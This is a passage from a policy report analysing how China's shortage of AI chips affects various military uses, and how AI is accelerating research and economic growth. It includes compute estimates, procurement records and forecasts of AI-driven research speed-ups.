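A drone needs only one small processor to recognise a tank, while a model that can break into a well-defended network may take tens of thousands of chips to train. China's shortage of AI chips therefore affects some military work badly and other work hardly at all, depending on how much computing the work takes and whether the chips have to travel with the weapon or can stay in a data centre.

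Chinese military writers expect AI to matter in almost every part of warfare. They describe the PLA's modernisation in three overlapping phases: mechanisation (modern machinery), informatisation (networks and data) and "intelligentisation" (using AI to make sense of the data and act on it faster). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) connects the third phase to a plan for paralysing an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command posts, with AI helping to find the weak points. Much of this is still an ambition. According to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*, Pentagon analysts think China is still developing the concepts and capabilities it would need.

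The table gives rough requirements for five kinds of military work, based on the examples and calculations that follow.

| Use | Where the chips sit | Chips needed | Needs the best models? | Could chip controls deny it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones and missiles | On board | One small chip each | No | No |
| Intelligence and targeting | Data centres | Tens to thousands | For some tasks | Only at very large scale |
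| Command and planning | Headquarters | Eight or more | Perhaps | No, but they could lower its quality |
| Cyber operations | Data centres | Tens to thousands | For the hardest targets | Partly, and for months |
| Weapons simulation | Supercomputers | Tens to thousands | No | No, but they could slow it |

### Chips inside drones and missiles

An enemy can jam a drone's radio link, so a drone that has to find its own target needs a processor on board. Data-centre chips draw too much power for this. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and the battery of a small camera drone, which holds about 80 watt-hours, would run it for seven minutes even if the propellers used none of the charge. Designers instead use modules that draw a few tens of watts.

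The PLA has tried to buy an Nvidia Jetson module for a 33-pound robot dog, according to Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers*. The strongest module in the Jetson Orin series has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,100, far below the American export-control limit of 4,800. American companies still can't legally sell one to a blacklisted military laboratory, but they can sell them to civilian robot makers, and the laboratory needs only one per robot.

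The AI in such a machine is usually a vision model, which picks out objects in a camera image and labels them. A developer can train one on a single eight-chip server in days. Chinese military researchers sometimes use restricted chips for this. For example, Reuters (2025) found a patent application in which the PLA Rocket Force University of Engineering described training a target detector on Nvidia A100s. But Bresnick (2026), who wants tighter controls, accepts in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* that many uses of computer vision don't require advanced chips.

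In three requests, the PLA sought at least eight Nvidia H20s to run DeepSeek's R1, a large language model. The model's size explains the number. R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so seven chips would hold the model but leave almost no room for the text it is processing.

A small drone can't carry eight H20 chips. Experts at a PLA artillery academy concluded that R1 was too large for small autonomous platforms, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. They reportedly thought DeepSeek's V3 was more compact and better suited, although it has the same number of parameters. An engineer could distil either model into a much smaller one, with some loss of ability. A vehicle has more room and power than a small drone. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco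 unveiled the P60, a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to carry out support missions on its own at 50 kilometres an hour.

### Intelligence analysis and targeting

Satellites, drones and intercepted messages supply far more material than analysts can review. Vision models can flag the images that contain ships or launchers, and language models can translate documents, summarise them and connect reports about the same unit. PLA patent applications describe using generative AI to write reports from public sources and process satellite images, according to Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company. The company thinks the PLA has very likely adapted both foreign models, including Meta's, and Chinese models for such work.

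The amount of computing needed depends on how much material the models have to process. Suppose 1,000 drones send back video, and a model examines one frame per second from each at 1,000 tokens a frame, for a total of a million tokens per second. At the rate assumed earlier, 1,000 tokens per second per chip, this would take 1,000 chips, or probably fewer, because chips process input tokens faster than they generate output. Comparing each frame with weeks of earlier footage could take many times more computing.

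The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which brings sensor data, maps and target lists together on one screen. A 2024 CSET study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that about 20 people using Maven could do targeting work comparable to that of a cell of about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of that gain came from putting the data in one place, which takes little AI.

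In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the corps' human analysts. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Training it on more pictures of tanks in snow would probably help with that more than extra chips would.

Both measurements were made before American forces widely used frontier language models. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in December it began offering Google's Gemini to its staff through a website called GenAI.mil. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Washington Post reported the next month that Maven, working with Claude, had suggested and ranked hundreds of targets for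 the American campaign in Iran. These reports are good evidence that the military uses Claude, but weak evidence that it benefits, because neither newspaper had measurements of how much the model improved speed or accuracy.

The same is true of two allied operations that Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, cited in testimony supporting export controls. One was Israel's first night of strikes on Iranian military and nuclear leaders in 2025, which he called the start of "intelligence-fused precision warfare". The other was Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, in which drones launched from inside Russia hit bombers on the ground. Feith described the drones as autonomous, but Ukraine's president said each had its own pilot. Any AI on the drones had to run on a small chip.

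### Command and planning

A decision support system gathers reports, estimates what the enemy will do and proposes plans. The PLA has a particular reason to want one, because Chinese strategists distrust their own officer corps and worry that it could fall behind in a fast-moving war. Probasco and colleagues found PLA tenders from 2023 and 2024 for software to predict social unrest and political tensions from news and social media, and to help commanders plan a response. Another tender was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

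The boldest claim for such a system comes from researchers at Xian Technological University, who said their DeepSeek-based program assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. If this is true, the program was 3,600 times as fast as the planners, but it didn't necessarily need much computing power. If the model wrote 100 tokens about each scenario, it would need about 21 chips to produce the million tokens in 48 seconds. But 100 tokens is only a short paragraph, and nobody outside the university knows how good the program's assessments were.

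According to the Jamestown Foundation, Chinese specialists report that V3 sometimes proposes unstable or high-risk tactics, such as assigning too many targets. Defence research institutes also found that the models' response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress, and that the tests were too small to inspire much confidence. More chips would help with response times but would do much less to improve the tactics, because researchers would still need realistic exercises to find out which plans were bad.

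US Air Force trials that began in 2025 have produced more useful measurements. Software took about ten seconds to produce options, while human teams took about 16 minutes. A general describing one early trial said not all of the software's options were viable. The Air Force later reported that 97 per cent of the best program's options were valid, against 48 per cent of the human teams' options. The exercises used prepared problems, so they are better evidence of the software's speed than of how it would cope with an enemy trying to deceive it.

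A headquarters can run a published planning model on one server. In November 2026, two House committees cited records of the PLA seeking servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The PLA has also explored using Chinese models on isolated internal networks to write software and run agents. Chip controls can affect only how good the PLA's next model is, because they can't take away one it already has on such a network.

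American companies have contributed to some of these models. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that the chairman of the House Select Committee on China cited Nvidia documents as evidence that the company gave DeepSeek extensive technical help. Nvidia was serving a commercial customer, and the military use came later. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a more direct military use, in which Chinese researchers used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

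### Cyber operations

The quality of the model matters most clearly in cyber operations. A hacking agent has to read unfamiliar software, find a flaw, work out how to exploit it and recover from its mistakes. A slightly weaker model may fail at one of those steps and achieve nothing.

More computing power also helps after training. In March 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that models got further through simulated attacks when it let them produce more tokens. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59 per cent. A chip producing 1,000 tokens a second would take about 28 hours to produce 100 million, so a unit with 1,000 chips could make more than 800 such attempts a day.

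An attacker can partly make up for a weaker model by trying repeatedly. Kimi K3 succeeded in one in ten attempts at the American and British network test, so it would need ten attempts on average, or about 280 chip-hours, while the best American models would need one or two. A state could easily supply the extra computing power, although every failed attempt gives the defender another chance to notice the attack. But repetition doesn't help with tasks the model can't do at all, which seem to include the most serious browser attacks in K3's case.

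A lead in this field gives defenders time. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it first gave access to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. If Chinese models reach the same level four to eight months later, as the government tests suggest, defenders have that long to do so. This delay is probably the best military argument for chip controls, though it depends on defenders using the time.

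The controls can't stop Chinese hackers from using American models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded. The group needed accounts with Anthropic but no advanced chips of its own.

Chinese developers may also be helping China's military hackers. The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China (2026) reported in an annex on the developer Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force that people linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees did not disclose what the visitors discussed. McFaul and Bresnick found a March 2025 request from a unit in Anhui for a cyber system that would work with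 DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", though the system was for training, not operational use.

Some cyber work needs powerful chips but involves no AI model. In January 2024 a military cybersecurity unit in Beijing sought four servers with Nvidia A100 chips that could run password-cracking software, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). With twice as many chips, such software can try twice as many guesses in the same time. But one extra random character can make a password up to 95 times harder to guess, so a long random password is still safe from a much larger machine.

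### Weapons simulation

Engineers simulate a warhead or missile by dividing it and the air around it into small cells, then calculating the pressure, temperature and motion in each cell at tiny steps of time. Halving the width of the cells requires eight times as many cells and usually twice as many time steps, so the work grows sixteenfold. A laboratory with a sixteenth of its rival's computing power can often run the same simulation in the same time at half the resolution, or at the same resolution by taking about sixteen times as long.

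Designing nuclear warheads does not require a frontier AI model. The United States designed the warheads in its current stockpile with computers far slower than one modern AI chip, although it also had nuclear tests to check the results. China has not conducted a nuclear test since 1996, which makes simulation more valuable to it. Engineers can speed up the work by training a small AI model on the results of many simulations and using it to estimate the results of new ones.

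AI chips aren't always the best chips for weapons simulations. Simulations usually need 64-bit numbers to keep small errors from building up, while AI developers prefer shorter numbers. Nvidia's B300, one of its best AI chips, is far slower at 64-bit arithmetic than the older H100. So although a rule based on total processing performance (TPP) covers most of the chips a weapons laboratory might want, it doesn't rank them by how useful they would be there.

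The known Chinese purchases are small. *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista 2026) describes an April 2026 contract in which Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, rented at least 24 A100s for structural and fluid simulations. At their top 64-bit speed, 24 A100s have about half a per cent of the peak performance of the upgraded Tianhe-2, a supercomputer China has had since 2017. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory sought 16 H100s for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors. China can do this kind of work on its own supercomputers, so a ban on American chips mostly makes the work less convenient.

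### What the PLA has tried to buy

Most of the public evidence on the PLA's use of chips comes from its tenders. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Many had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. None was for a major weapon. Probasco and colleagues couldn't tell which projects had worked or whether units had adopted the results.

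The largest study of the chips themselves, Costello's *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), covers 2019 to 2025. Costello examined more than 3,800 procurement records for the data company WireScreen and identified 374 companies in the supply network. The New York Times reported the findings on 1 June 2026. Military units sought Nvidia chips by name or specification in more than 500 cases. The buyers came from nearly every branch of the armed forces and included units that simulate nuclear explosions, carry out cyberattacks and plan war games. The Cyberspace Force bought more American AI technology than any other branch.

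The records include cases in which suppliers agreed to deliver the chips, but they don't include the deliveries. Many chips very likely arrived, since units kept ordering for years, but the records can't show how many. Costello's statement to the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military is therefore too strong.

The records are better evidence of the controls' effects. After the rules of 2022 and 2023, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a leading research centre of the Cyberspace Force, failed to complete some purchases and had to re-advertise them in another form. Military buyers lowered their technical requirements, brought in shell companies and rented more computing power from commercial data centres. Costello thinks they took about a year to adapt, which is a significant disruption but falls far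 short of denying them the technology.

Nearly half of the requests for specific models were for the A100 or the A800, according to The Wire China. Nvidia released the A100 in 2020. Either the PLA doesn't need the newest chips for much of its work or it has learned not to ask for them. In either case, keeping the latest Blackwell chips out of China would affect these buyers less than it would affect DeepSeek.

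The prices don't suggest severe scarcity either. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical's management school paid about $61,500 each for two H200s, roughly twice the $30,000 often assumed. But in January the university's cybersecurity school had signed two seven-month contracts to rent servers with eight H200s each, for about $62,000 per contract. If each contract covered one server, the school paid around $1.50 per chip-hour, which would be cheap even in the United States. A small military customer could apparently rent restricted chips without paying a large premium.

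### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia says the Chinese military doesn't need its products. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. He said China had enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare", and that it made no sense for one country's military to depend on the other's technology.

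The figure of 100,000 chips is reasonable for training the largest models, but running a finished model takes far fewer, as the PLA's requests for eight H20s show. The "millions to spare" are also doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will have made about 2.3 million AI chips in 2025 and 2026 combined, and Huawei has admitted that it can't meet demand.

Rizzo's main point is stronger. The PLA could probably manage without Nvidia for most purposes. One per cent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 would be 15,000 chips, and Beijing could supply the armed forces first. The PLA has also hired contractors that advertise their use of Huawei hardware.

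The PLA may prefer Nvidia chips even if it can do without them. Over roughly two years, researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and seven other universities with defence ties filed 35 patent applications that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chips and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Reuters. Some of the researchers may have just had old Nvidia chips and software written for them. The Wire China found that around a fifth of Nvidia's partners in China had sought to supply organisations that were blacklisted or linked to the PLA. Nvidia has a commercial reason to play down this demand, but its critics often treat evidence that the PLA wants the chips as proof that it needs them.

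The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in November 2026 that China was trying to evade the controls to get the chips behind its "intelligentization drive". It also called the gap in computing power "substantial, largely due to U.S. export controls" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US commission says China’s military is seeking Nvidia’s most advanced chips*). That gap is between the two countries as a whole, so the PLA could have all the chips it wants even if Chinese companies don't have enough.

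### How much a few thousand chips could do

Many weapons run on decades-old chips, and newer military uses need few modern ones. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. If the PLA obtained 1 per cent of these, it could run 132,000 AI agents at once on 6,600 H100-equivalents, at the earlier rate of 20 agents per chip. Giving each of the PLA's roughly two million active personnel an agent that worked all day would take 100,000 chips, about 5 per cent of the computing power in China at the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips. Beijing could requisition that many if it thought the agents were worth it.

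Other shortages may hold the PLA back more. An army needs labelled images of the enemy's equipment, secure networks that still work under attack, and realistic tests. It also needs officers who know when to overrule the software. An earlier CSET review of dozens of articles in Chinese defence journals found experts worried about data, sensors and testing. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at China's National University of Defense Technology, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research only "to some degree". He might have wanted to play down the damage, but the procurement records fit his description.

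Defenders of the controls can accept most of this. Bresnick calls the controls a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time, and doesn't expect them to endanger Chinese military AI "across the board". He argues that fusing data from many sensors, running large models and supporting decisions all take advanced computing, so a shortage could keep the PLA from using AI widely even if every unit can try it. The PLA also gets its best models from civilian companies, which are short of chips.

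The argument about scale applies best to intelligence analysis, because the number of sensors can grow almost without limit. In a war, the PLA might want to watch tens of thousands of video feeds while running cyber operations and planning several campaigns. It probably couldn't rely on rented chips in Malaysia, since it would have to send secret data abroad and the owner could cut it off. It would have to take chips from Chinese companies instead. The controls would make that choice harder for Beijing but wouldn't prevent it.

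The argument about model quality fits cyber operations best, partly because a hacking unit can start using a new model within days of getting a copy. If Chinese models are eight months behind, a Chinese unit's tools are too. But an army might need two years to test a planning system, connect it to its networks and teach officers to use it. By then its model would be out of date, even if the country's best laboratory had not been behind at the start.

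## What AI computing power adds to science and economic growth

Civilian uses of AI can also make a country stronger. Better research and higher productivity make it richer, so it can afford more ships and engineers, but this happens slowly. If AI raised American growth from 2 to 3 per cent a year for a decade, the economy would end up about 10 per cent larger than otherwise, and so would a military budget fixed at 3 per cent of output. China's official military budget has recently grown by about 7 per cent a year, a rate that adds 10 per cent in about a year and a half.

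AI companies use their own models to do AI research. If better models speed up the development of the next ones, a small early lead could grow quickly.

### How chips become research

Computing power contributes to most research by supplying labour. A laboratory gives a problem to many copies of an AI model, lets them work in parallel for hours, and keeps the results that pass a test. This works best when results are easy to test, as with formal proofs, which a computer can check quickly. Testing an enzyme takes longer because a biologist has to make it to find out what it does.

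The parts of a project that AI can't speed up therefore limit the gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Here s is the share of the project's time that AI affects, and k is how many times faster AI makes that work. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, two for design and eight for laboratory tests, clinical trials and approval. If AI agents make the design work ten times faster, the drug takes 8.2 years, a speed-up of 1.22. Even if design took no time, the drug would still take eight years. In pure mathematics s is close to 1, so the whole project speeds up almost as much as the work AI affects.

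### Proofs, enzymes and hurricanes

Mathematics has therefore moved fastest. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the central open problems in the theory of computing (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Twelve days later, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves from 1991, and by the next day the proof was in a form that a computer could check.

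People now have to keep up with AI's output. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of its October manuscripts after a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

These proofs add almost nothing directly to national strength. The Unique Games result mostly rules out shortcuts that programmers might have looked for. But OpenAI also lists advances in cryptography among its results, and a state could immediately use a new way of breaking a cipher. The proofs matter more as evidence that models can solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, since some problems in code-breaking, chip design and AI research are also mathematical.

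Anthropic's search for enzymes is closer to practical use. About 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. That is about 20,000 agent-hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. At the earlier rate of 20 agents per chip, the search would have needed about 48 chips, so export controls could hardly prevent a Chinese laboratory from doing the same.

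A month later, nobody knew what the new system did. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), a former doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen said the discovery was essentially the same as unpublished work there, so human biologists may have been about as far along. CRISPR took 11 years to go from the first gene-editing experiments in 2012 to an approved treatment. If the new system proves useful, it could eventually support a valuable industry, but by then Chinese laboratories will have had years to study it.

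Google DeepMind's hurricane model forecasts storms three days ahead as well, on average, as earlier models did two days ahead, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). An extra day's warning lets a port move its ships and a city evacuate fewer people unnecessarily. Navies need weather forecasts too. But training an AI weather model takes little compute. Huawei trained Pangu-Weather, a leading model when it came out in 2023, on 192 Nvidia V100 chips, which date from 2017.

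None of these three results needed a hundred thousand chips for the final piece of work, although training the general models behind the first two took a great many. A national advantage is more likely to come from giving such models to every laboratory in the country. OpenAI is providing free access to 100,000 academic researchers, and serving that many scientists takes far more inference than one search for enzymes. In January 2026 the company also named the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories also design nuclear weapons, among its research partners (OpenAI, 2026).

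### A model of AI that speeds up AI research

AI research is mostly digital, so it has no clinical trials or greenhouses to wait for. It still needs experiments, and those need chips. A simple model has two parts:

yearly research effort = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

software efficiency = (total research effort so far)^r

Software efficiency is how much AI work a chip can do. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour relative to experiments, and the exponent r is how productive research is. If r is 1.4, doubling all the research ever done makes software about 2.6 times as efficient. The second equation also reflects that ideas get harder to find, because each doubling of total research takes twice as much effort as the one before.

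Now suppose AI does all the labour, on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes more efficient, the same chips supply more labour, and research effort rises. Doubling total effort raises the yearly effort by a factor of 2^(a × r). The next doubling needs twice as much effort, so it comes sooner only if the yearly effort has more than doubled. The condition for acceleration is therefore:

a × r > 1

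Erdil, an AI economist who expects slow progress, and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated r at roughly 0.8 for a chess program and 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. The table also shows r = 3 for comparison.

| Importance of labour (a) | r | a × r | Time for each doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 18% shorter than the last |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 19% longer |
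| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 16% longer |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 11% shorter |

With r at 1.4, research keeps accelerating if experiments don't matter and slows down if they matter as much as labour. Much of the disagreement about an "intelligence explosion" is about how much experiments matter. The assumption that the number of chips is fixed is also unrealistic. If companies keep buying chips, progress can stay fast even when a × r is below 1. If more efficient software also reduces the computing power that experiments need, the condition for accelerating progress is easier to meet.

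In the model, chips run both the AI agents and the experiments. A country with an eighth of another's chips and the same level of software can therefore put in only an eighth as much research effort.

A lead could then grow even if both sides' stocks of chips grew equally fast. Take the earlier example of a leader with eight times the follower's effective compute, where both sides' chips and algorithms each improve fourfold a year. If automated research doubles the pace of the leader's algorithmic progress, its algorithms improve sixteenfold in a year, and its advantage rises from 8 times to 32 times. The follower's lag grows from 9 months to 15. Freezing the follower's stock of chips for the year instead would increase the leader's advantage by the same amount. This calculation assumes that the follower neither learns the leader's new methods nor automates its own research.

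### What the companies have measured

OpenAI's figures show much more activity but a less certain gain in progress. Its paper *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often agents completed, without help, the research tasks that staff gave them. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. According to The Rundown AI, the mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may simply have learned which tasks to delegate.

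Results vary widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference systems. Interviewed researchers complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". They said humans came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

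The median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. At $3 per chip-hour, that sum would rent 33 chips around the clock, though the agents used fewer than that because list prices include a profit. To match this, a Chinese company with 50,000 chips and 1,000 researchers would have to devote up to two-thirds of its chips to agents, which could leave as little as a third for experiments and customers.

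Experiments also compete for chips. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes compute as a limit that may become more important as others ease. When new security rules that August cut the chips assigned to certain experiments on OpenAI's Astra models by 59 per cent in a week, experiments on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, evidently because researchers already had other uses for it.

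The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic, where METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to work for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

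Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes METR's finding as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is at least consistent with it having something that competitors would benefit from copying.

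Google reached a different conclusion in its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), where a heading reads "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment.

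| Company | Measure in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of 2–4 hours that agents finished unaided | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work led by Claude | Under 1% in February, 26% in August |
| Anthropic, measured by METR | Benchmark progress compared with its earlier rate | 1.9 times |
| Google | Overall speed of AI research | No significant acceleration |

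The first two rows measure how much work agents do, while the last two measure how fast models improve, so OpenAI and Google could both be right. AI can write much of a company's code while a shortage of chips or good ideas slows the rest of the work. By late November, though, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Companies have some reason to understate acceleration in a safety report, where it may call for new safeguards, and to overstate it in an interview.

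Faster progress can also have other causes. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability since 2023, apparently because developers had introduced reasoning models. That explanation fits METR's result less well, because the first reasoning models came out in 2024, during the period METR used as its baseline.

### How much faster the researchers work

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment.

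If chips and algorithms each normally contribute half the growth in effective compute, and chips keep improving at their old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. If labour and experiments matter equally (a = 0.5 in the model above), labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the rough estimate to ten times because ideas have also become harder to find since the acceleration began. That is equivalent to each researcher doing ten days of work in one.

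Anthropic's staff informally report a productivity gain of about 12 times. But in OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team for three months' access to frontier agents. On the simplest reading, 60 people with agents are as productive as 100 without them, a gain of about 1.7 times. The companies may differ, and people judge their own productivity poorly, but the two answers are hard to reconcile.

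An estimate based on code output falls in between. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In all of Kwa's models, coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is a strong one, given that researchers complain of slop.

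### Fast and slow forecasts

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that its AI timelines had become only slightly shorter. METR's assessment then persuaded the group to shorten them sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

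They calculate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. This follows from METR's figures, since 80 per cent of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that speed by November. They then extended several trends, including the pace of model improvement, the share of work that Anthropic's models do and staff reports of productivity. Most of these methods give a date in 2027, and one gives a date in mid-2028.

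The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from the same company. If METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is closer to the truth, the same calculation gives a speed-up from AI of only 1.3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change their main conclusions.

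Erdil remains much more cautious. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil has long doubted that software alone can drive such an explosion, because progress also needs experiments and data. This view corresponds to a low value of *a* in the model above. OpenAI's remarks about compute support it. METR's assessment is evidence against it, or at least against the idea that the need for experiments has already stopped AI from speeding up research.

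The two views have different consequences for export controls. If Lifland and colleagues are right, a few months' lead in 2027 could matter more than a few years' lead in 2035, and chips that reach China before 2027 are especially valuable. They also think China will probably be able to steal the methods for training such a system, and perhaps the model itself. Its smaller supply of chips would then be the main remaining obstacle. On Erdil's forecast, Chinese chipmakers have until 2040 to catch up.

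### Growth in the wider economy

Outside the AI companies, a simple growth model multiplies two numbers:

productivity gain = share of work affected × average cost saving

The MIT economist Acemoglu used this approach in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that within ten years AI would affect tasks worth 4.6 per cent of the American economy and cut their total cost by about 14 per cent, for a gain of less than 0.7 per cent over the decade. His cost savings came from studies of early chatbots, so they are probably far too low for agents that can work alone for hours. If AI instead affects a quarter of all work and saves 40 per cent of its cost, the gain is 10 per cent, or about one percentage point a year.

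Much larger gains face the same limit as the drug project. If AI did half the economy's work instantly and for free, but the other half stayed as slow as before, output could at most double. People would still need builders, nurses and lorry drivers, and would spend a growing share of their money on them. Substitution can ease the limit, for example when a video call replaces a flight. Removing it would require AI that can also do physical work, which takes robots as well as chips.

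A short lag in AI reduces an economy's output only slightly. If AI adds one percentage point a year to American growth and China gets the same benefit eight months later, China's economy will be about 0.7 per cent smaller than if it had kept pace, which is less than it normally grows in a quarter. A shortage of chips for running AI agents could reduce output more, because Chinese companies might have a good enough model but be unable to use it widely.

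### Who is using AI at work

American businesses do not yet use AI widely. About a quarter of them use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), though the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 per cent of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

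Estimates of how many people in China use AI vary widely. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government body, counted 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, or 43 per cent of the population. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) put the share of working-age people using AI at about 16 per cent in China and 28 per cent in the United States. Microsoft has little data from Chinese apps, while the Chinese count probably includes people who hardly use AI. Neither figure measures use by businesses, so it is unclear which country's companies use AI more.

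American output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than in most of the previous two decades, but economists can't yet say how much of that growth came from AI. Chinese output per worker rose by 4.9 per cent in 2024, according to official figures, but most of that growth surely came from new machinery and from people moving into better jobs.

### Factories, robots and electricity

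Even with weaker AI, China could gain more than the United States by using it more widely. If American models cut costs by 30 per cent in a tenth of the US economy, they would save 3 per cent overall. Chinese models that cut costs by only 20 per cent, but in a fifth of China's economy, would save 4 per cent. Beijing is seeking this kind of wide use with its target of 90 per cent AI integration by 2030, though a target doesn't ensure that factory managers will find AI useful.

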